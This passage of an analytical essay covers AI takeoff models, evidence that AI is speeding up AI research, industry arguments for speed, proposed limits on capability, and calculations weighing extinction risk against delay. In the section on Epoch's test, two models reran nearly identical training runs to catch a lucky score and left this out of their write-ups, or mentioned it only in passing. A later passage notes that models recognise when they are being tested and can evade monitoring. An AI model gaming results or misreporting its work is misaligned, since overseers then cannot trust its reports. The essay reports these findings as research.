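In the standard equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord's August 2026 paper shows that this is an accident of how economists write the equation. They assume that *A* grows at a rate proportional to some power of *A*. He replaces the power with any function *f*(*A*) and adds up the time needed for each small gain:

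time to reach infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from the starting level upwards

If *f*(*A*) is *A*², the total is finite and growth reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, the total is infinite, and growth is doubly exponential, as in Kurzweil's model of computing, but *A* stays finite at every date.

As *A* rises from a thousand to a million, the percentage growth rate goes up a thousandfold under the first function but only doubles under the second. Economists might call the second case a fluke, since it falls in a very narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord answers that the zone looks narrow only to someone who has already assumed the function is a power of *A*, and that nobody knows the true function.

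His other point concerns the generation time, which Chalmers's premises leave out. If each generation of AI takes three months to build its successor, and the improvements keep growing from 2-fold to 4-fold, 8-fold, 16-fold and so on, the machines are 1,024 times as capable after a year and about 70 billion times as capable after two. This growth is spectacular, but capability stays finite at every later date. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

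This does little to reassure anyone worried about safety. The difference between infinity and 70 billion would hardly matter to a donor. But companies and governments could observe the generation time and perhaps control it, whereas nobody can look up the value of β.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published some of the most direct evidence yet on the pace of progress. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its log-perplexity, or loss, measures how badly it predicts text that the developer has held back. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a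 model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at a loss of 0.76.

Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. They analysed the loss of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. A line with one bend fits the points well. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

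A believer in the intelligence explosion would expect a bend of this kind, but other causes could produce one too. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, although it says that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more detailed version of this explanation, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit before. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but reasonably treats it as the default explanation unless a more exciting one proves more convincing.

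The bend is also large in large part because the line before it was so flat. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. According to his figures, which appear in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. From 2023 to 2025, then, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss barely changed. The sevenfold change describes one stage of training, and AI as a whole did not speed up by nearly that much.

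The measurement is also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

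Pachocki bases his argument for expecting an explosion on an analogy with mathematics. Mathematical results arrived in an avalanche once the models were good enough, and he thinks discoveries about training could do the same as soon as 2027. He concedes that research on training depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure that difference. A machine can check a proof with very little computation, but checking an idea about training may take a large part of a data centre.

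### AI as an assistant and AI as a researcher

METR came closer to identifying a cause at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and thought that AI explained most of it. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* puts AI's share of the speed-up at perhaps 80 percent, a figure METR's researchers called uncertain. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

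This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details would show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

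In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released. To that extent, Anthropic resembles UberTool, which planned to keep its best tools for its own use. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which, if true, makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation for what they found.

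A single doubling of the pace fits either column of the table above. The columns differ in whether later doublings take less time, and one year of data is too little to show that. AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A better method like this can speed up progress even if AI did not invent it.

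Two figures in METR's assessment may indicate a bottleneck. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had less than doubled in speed. In the earlier example with σ at ½, a 12-fold increase in research labour multiplies research effort by about 1.8. The match is partly luck, because the staff gave their estimates in informal polls and interviews, people often overrate such gains, and the best model had been available for only part of the year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

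The growth model depends on AI that can replace human researchers altogether, not just assist them. Epoch AI tested for this directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a new training technique. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

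Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, or a generous 35 percent if we ignore how much its method slowed training. It apparently did this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. In its working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. An employer would have to check everything such a researcher reported, so human attention would become another bottleneck.

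Newer models came out before Epoch had finished. Their training data probably included the paper, but they still failed to match its results. This suggests they had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

Epoch's test shows that these models could not do this piece of research alone on a budget of a few thousand dollars. The test covered only one paper, and the companies have better models and far more computing power. It also provides little evidence about models that work alongside people, which is how METR found Anthropic using them. The two results are compatible, since METR's researchers also concluded, according to the stol.it report, that AI cannot yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the most important stages of training.

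Results on cheaper tasks are similar. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people in the contest spend about $2,500 in labour for each 1 percent gain in speed, so $10,000 would buy about 4 percent. The two best AI models gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and two older ones made no real progress. The models were most competitive on small budgets, where they could find the easy improvements, and fell behind as spending rose. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain.

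Most tests of AI as a researcher use tasks like this one, with a score that a computer can check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that success on such tasks reveals little about research in which nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from benchmarks predict, and that the gap is growing. This is a fair objection to predicting a date for superintelligence by extending a benchmark curve. The speed-up at Anthropic still counts as evidence, because it happened with assistants that have these same faults.

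Better tests of autonomous research would help, because the record of capabilities will always be out of date. METR (2026) points out that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only once a model has them. People outside the companies may have to wait longer, until someone releases the model or lets them examine it.

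## The case made by companies and investors, 2015 to 2026

In 2000 Yudkowsky rejected venture capital because he thought investors would be slow and would insist on owning the software. OpenAI also began with donors, but it soon wanted more money than donors would give. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others. Its founding statement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion. By OpenAI's later account, only about $135 million arrived, and in 2017 its leaders concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for computers.

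In 2019 they set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take outside investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The company later advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once machines matched human abilities. Altman told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to give investors a return. His plan resembled Good's expectation that an intelligent machine would tell its owners how to control it.

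In October 2025 OpenAI abandoned the cap on profits. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit kept about 26 percent of it.

### Paying for influence

In March 2017, before the investors came, Open Philanthropy tried to buy influence over OpenAI with a grant of $30 million over three years, nearly twice what it has given MIRI in total. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not from the extra research its money would fund. The grant was a bet that, if OpenAI was going to be a leading developer anyway, a voice in its safety decisions would be worth more than another paper from a small institute.

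The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner then left the board. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the removal last without the support of the staff and of Microsoft, which supplied the computers. The grant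 may still have improved OpenAI's safety work in its early years, but nobody can say what the company would have done without it.

### The sums now

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. In March 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time* that Anthropic raised $13 billion that September at a valuation of $183 billion.

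Fourteen months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Together the two sales raised $107.3 billion, more than 100 times the $1 billion that Yudkowsky gave in 2000 as the upper figure for the last stage of his plan. The IPO is a record only when compared with the $75 billion that SpaceX first raised in June. Extra shares took SpaceX's total to $85.7 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

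An investor doesn't have to believe in a singularity to buy shares in AI companies. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second. The private buyers included Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power or chips and gain when AI companies spend more. A donor gets nothing back unless AI turns out well. The companies have still kept making arguments about how AI will turn out, because they also need the consent of governments, employees and the public.

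### Abundance

Altman gave the economic version of the first argument in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He reasoned that as machines do more of the work, labour gets cheaper, and so does whatever it produces. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, prices would fall to about 3 percent of their starting level in ten years.

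Altman saw that the owners of companies and land would collect most of the gains. He therefore proposed that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and share the money among all adults. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in a decade:

2.5% × $160 trillion ÷ 250 million adults = $16,000 a year each

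He lowered this to about $13,500 because the tax itself would reduce the value of the assets. Congress has not passed such a tax, and without one the argument implies that goods will be cheap and shareholders very rich. It also implies that land, which machines cannot manufacture, will get more expensive while other things get cheaper.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI systems to produce original insights in 2026, which they have done at least in mathematics, and robots to do real-world tasks in 2027. He proposed first aligning AI with what people want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

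In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says more about how the benefits would come. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. He thinks slow cell growth, missing data, and the pace of regulators and patients would limit them. Even so, he expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Anthropic adopted his view of when such systems would arrive. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House, in which the company said it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027.

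Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made the case to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) starts from the fact that countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has produced less. Clark thinks AI can reverse this because one underlying model now helps with mathematics, drug design and laboratory robots. As evidence, he says that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But code output measures effort, and METR found that the company's models had been improving only 1.9 times as fast, so progress has sped up much less than coding has. The gap may be larger in medicine, where experiments are slow.

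If the premises hold, advanced AI would be worth having, as many opponents of haste accept, but it does not follow that anybody should pay to get it sooner. A person who wants these benefits could reasonably choose the slower and safer route, since a world that cures cancer in 2045 still gets the cure.

### Delay costs lives

One argument against slowing AI is that some people will be dead by 2045. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He also listed existential risk as one of the names used by what he described as a long campaign to demoralise society.

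Bostrom has since put the idea more carefully, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile response by Haggstrom, quotes the comparison. Some 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. The comparison explains why a person might accept some risk, but how much it could justify depends on a calculation about life expectancy.

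Amodei has a personal reason to take this argument seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He mentions the death near the start of an essay that calls for AI to slow down, so he evidently does not think that such deaths settle the matter.

Andreessen's version assumes, without argument, that slower progress at the frontier means slower progress in medicine. Companies could hold back their most powerful systems while hospitals and drug firms kept using existing models. Reaching an AI advance a year sooner would also bring a cure forward by a full year only if nothing else were delaying the cure. If patients are waiting on clinical trials, more capable AI will mostly add to the number of drugs waiting to be tested.

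The charge of murder is also flawed because it includes the people AI would save but omits anyone it might kill. If a hurried system causes a catastrophe, haste is as much to blame for those deaths as delay is for the others. The argument therefore rests on the assumption that the risk is small enough, so it can't be used to show this.

Haggstrom objects instead that nobody has asked humanity for its consent, as a surgeon would ask a patient. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. One could reply that nobody has asked the dying to consent to a delay either, but a patient normally has the right to refuse an operation, even if refusing will shorten his life.

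Andreessen named two anonymous online advocates of effective accelerationism among the patron saints of his outlook. The movement, usually called e/acc, began in 2022, and its name is a dig at effective altruism. One of its founders wrote as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a chip start-up. In their early texts, the founders argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy. They held that intelligence and markets are good at this, so people should help both grow as fast as possible.

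The "therefore" is the weak point, because an outcome that physics guarantees needs no help, and if physics does not guarantee it, people still have to decide whether they want it. The movement's founders also declared no particular allegiance to biological life. People who hold that view can welcome a future in which machines replace humans, so they are poor allies for anyone who wants faster AI to save patients.

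### Rivals will build it anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment fund, made the best-known case based on rivalry in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms were each producing a gain of about 3.2 times a year, or tenfold together. Over four years, that makes a factor of 10,000, in addition to any gains from turning chatbots into agents. He called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that huge numbers of automated researchers could then do ten years of work on algorithms in a year or less.

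Aschenbrenner then argued that whoever has superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage, and that China can build it or steal it from laboratories with poor security. He concluded that the United States must get there first, with money for enormous computing clusters and, in the end, a government project. He also valued a long lead for safety, because a country that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment and still be first.

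That last point is the best part of the argument, but it can go wrong. Suppose an American developer will reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and a Chinese one in 30. The American developer can pause for six months and finish its safety work by month 30. Now suppose new capital lets it reach that level in month 12, and the Chinese developer, alarmed and copying what it can, speeds up and gets there in month 20. The new capital has increased the lead from six months to eight, but the safety work now has to be finished by month 20 instead of month 30.

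Holding the rival back doesn't have this defect. If limits on chip exports delayed the Chinese developer from month 30 to month 36, the American one would have until month 36. Rivalry is therefore a better argument for export controls and tighter security than for investment in faster AI. Amodei (2026) uses this form of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slowdown. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and he wants to keep that lead as large as possible.

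Nobody has said how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Tests of general ability have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, yet Americans still talk as if China were about to catch up. Qian finds the usual reasons for this fear weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If fear of China grows regardless of the evidence, no lead will ever feel safe enough for the United States to slow down.

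Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, so a lead of months would not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

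Defenders of the race can say that a pause gives up ground in return for a promise that may not come. That loss is real, but temporary if the pause is short. The argument from rivalry, like Vinge's argument from competitive advantage, fails if the winner could not control what it had built. In that case, the two governments would share an interest in stopping, unlike in an ordinary arms race.

### Careful builders at the frontier

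In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. OpenAI was meant to be the careful alternative to Google, as Anthropic was to OpenAI six years later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed. It depends on how developers train their systems, how well they understand their inner workings, and whether they will hold a system back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks that if several groups can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal who they are. He adds that a careful company's success can change how the others behave, which he calls a race to the top.

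There is some evidence for this. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Financial Express article *‘We must slow the pace’*. Amodei also asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's good practices made them choose it. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

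Another of his reasons for working at the frontier is that researchers can only study dangers that exist. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The point about early models is plausible, but it supports giving safety researchers access to advanced systems more than it supports building the next one.

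Critics object that each careful AI developer is also one more competitor. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and that this encourages others to join both races. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who thinks that organisations end up speeding up AI's arrival whatever their original goal.

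Amodei's own account supports the objection. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, including at Anthropic. His company was therefore contributing to the acceleration that now worried him. Staying at the frontier is also expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and it must keep selling better models to cover such costs. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports an estimate of about $20 billion for Amodei's personal stake, so he too would lose money from a long delay.

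The case for building AI therefore depends on whether the builder's good influence outweighs the speed it adds to AI development. A company could make this easier to judge by saying in advance what would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman's earlier essay *The Gentle Singularity* had treated solving alignment as clearing the way for superintelligence. Now he and Brockman warned that even a perfectly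 aligned system might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding, and said that they would rather never build such a system than give up that control. Altman wrote that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

They still wanted companies to compete. In September, OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would spare a cautious company that disadvantage, a problem Legg had raised in 2008.

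They chose perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on a level they would not pass until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. OpenAI did not name the level, but Pachocki expected new and unforeseen abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace METR measured for 2026, going from 0.76, where the mathematical breakthroughs began, to 0.70 takes less than five months, so a limit near 0.70 would constrain developers very soon.

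Pachocki admitted that laboratories test their models on different texts, which makes losses hard to compare, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. As models approach that limit, a small drop in loss may reflect a large gain in intelligence.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve, offered to collaborate, and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he found three faults in using loss as the basis for a limit. One was that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

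凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a developer could also evade the limit with almost no effort, because changes to the training method can make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more of the second, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models, which learn more in the first stage, also do somewhat better on its automated tests of misalignment. IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan concedes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes such scores harder to trust. He also concedes part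 of OpenAI's case, because stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

He would prefer to track not only loss but also what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures could work alongside a rule that Amodei proposed on the same day as OpenAI's limits. Under that rule, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

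Congressman Greg Casar answered that "laws are better" than blog posts and renewed his call, with Senator Bernie Sanders, for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still considers a pause or a ban infeasible and undesirable. He gives the same reasons as for building AI, which are that the benefits are great, authoritarian states must not get there first, and careful people can make AI safe. But he and Altman now accept that these reasons do not justify going as fast as possible, whereas Andreessen called delaying AI murder, and a 90-day waiting period would delay it.

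## How much risk would justify how much speed: calculations of 2024 to 2026

Andreessen counted only the deaths that slower AI would fail to prevent. Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each built models that also count the deaths faster AI might cause. The extinction risk acceptable under these models ranges from almost 100 percent to zero, depending mostly on assumptions about the value of a longer or richer life.

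### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today. In his earlier *Astronomical Waste*, the interests of future people had determined the answer. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence cures ageing, so everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

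Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence today kills everyone at once. The launch raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

So *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33 percent. If life also got better, so that a year after the launch was worth two of today's, the limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

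In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that 1,400 was a somewhat arbitrary figure. He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because some opponents of AI had implied the opposite. The calculation does show this, but only for the average person. If one person in ten got the treatment, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. The limit would still be 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would face the risk without any benefit.

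### How long to wait

A patient can postpone a risky operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model allows the same for AI. Let *p* be the risk that a launch kills everyone, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ the share of people who die each year before the launch. Waiting another year cuts the risk by *r* × *p*. But a share *m*₀ of people die in the meantime, and each of them loses the 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting equals the loss:

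*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

The term *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and accounts for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. The table gives the best wait for several starting points.

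| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast research requires only a short wait. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. At a rate of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is therefore to launch immediately, despite a 50 percent chance of killing everybody.

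These waits depend heavily on *m*₀, and 2.5 percent is too high. In a world of 8.2 billion people it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, whereas Bostrom's introduction gives 170,000. The rate is too high because everyone in the model is equally likely to die in any year, while most real deaths occur among the old, who are a minority. The high rate doesn't affect the 97 percent figure, which depends only on life expectancy. But at the real death rate of about 0.76 percent a year, the same formula puts the optimal launch at a risk of 6 percent instead of 18.6. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the wait then grows from eight months to about 11 years.

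### Discounting, better lives and a late pause

If people discount later benefits at 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years to them now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk that would justify launching now rather than never from 97 percent to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, that limit rises to 72 percent.

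Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which twice as much life is worth about 1.7 times as much. He combines it with the 3 percent discount and the doubled quality of life. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the best wait is then about one year when the initial risk is 20 percent and about eight years when it is 50 percent. Launching after either wait still carries roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The curve comes from studies of choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of 1,400 years.

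Bostrom's practical advice comes from a further model, in which safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The first 16 months would nearly halve the risk. If the system is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk annually until then, the best pause before releasing it is nine months for a present risk of 20 percent and 16 months for one of 50 percent. If people could also speed up development, the best plan in both cases would be to build the system at once and then pause for 16 months, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

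Many of the pauses Bostrom calculates end exactly when a phase of fast research ends, so his advice follows closely from the schedule he assumed. It also requires a developer that can pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and a company with that lead can't pause alone for 16 months. If nobody can arrange the pause, moving quickly to the point where it would begin only brings the danger sooner.

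Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban. Rather than a global prohibition, he prefers that the leading developer pause and use up its lead, partly because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. For the same reason, it may end before the safety work is finished.

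A fixed date is also a poor rule if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom therefore models a developer who launches sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and lowers the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. Both scenarios require a developer who is willing to delay the launch when test results are bad.

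### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's results depend on longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024, starts with economic gains instead. In its first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year people use it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1 percent figure.

Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. The 1 percent risk from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That year also brings a gain of 10 percent, so people should continue. As they get richer, they value a year of life more relative to additional goods. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

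How soon people stop depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People go on for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent, and end up 55 times richer if they survive. If γ is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before. People stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent, and are 57 percent richer if they survive.

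The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the first year of AI brings a loss worth 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent, so people should not use AI at all, even if γ is 1.

Jones's second model has a single risk, which people run once when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
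|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

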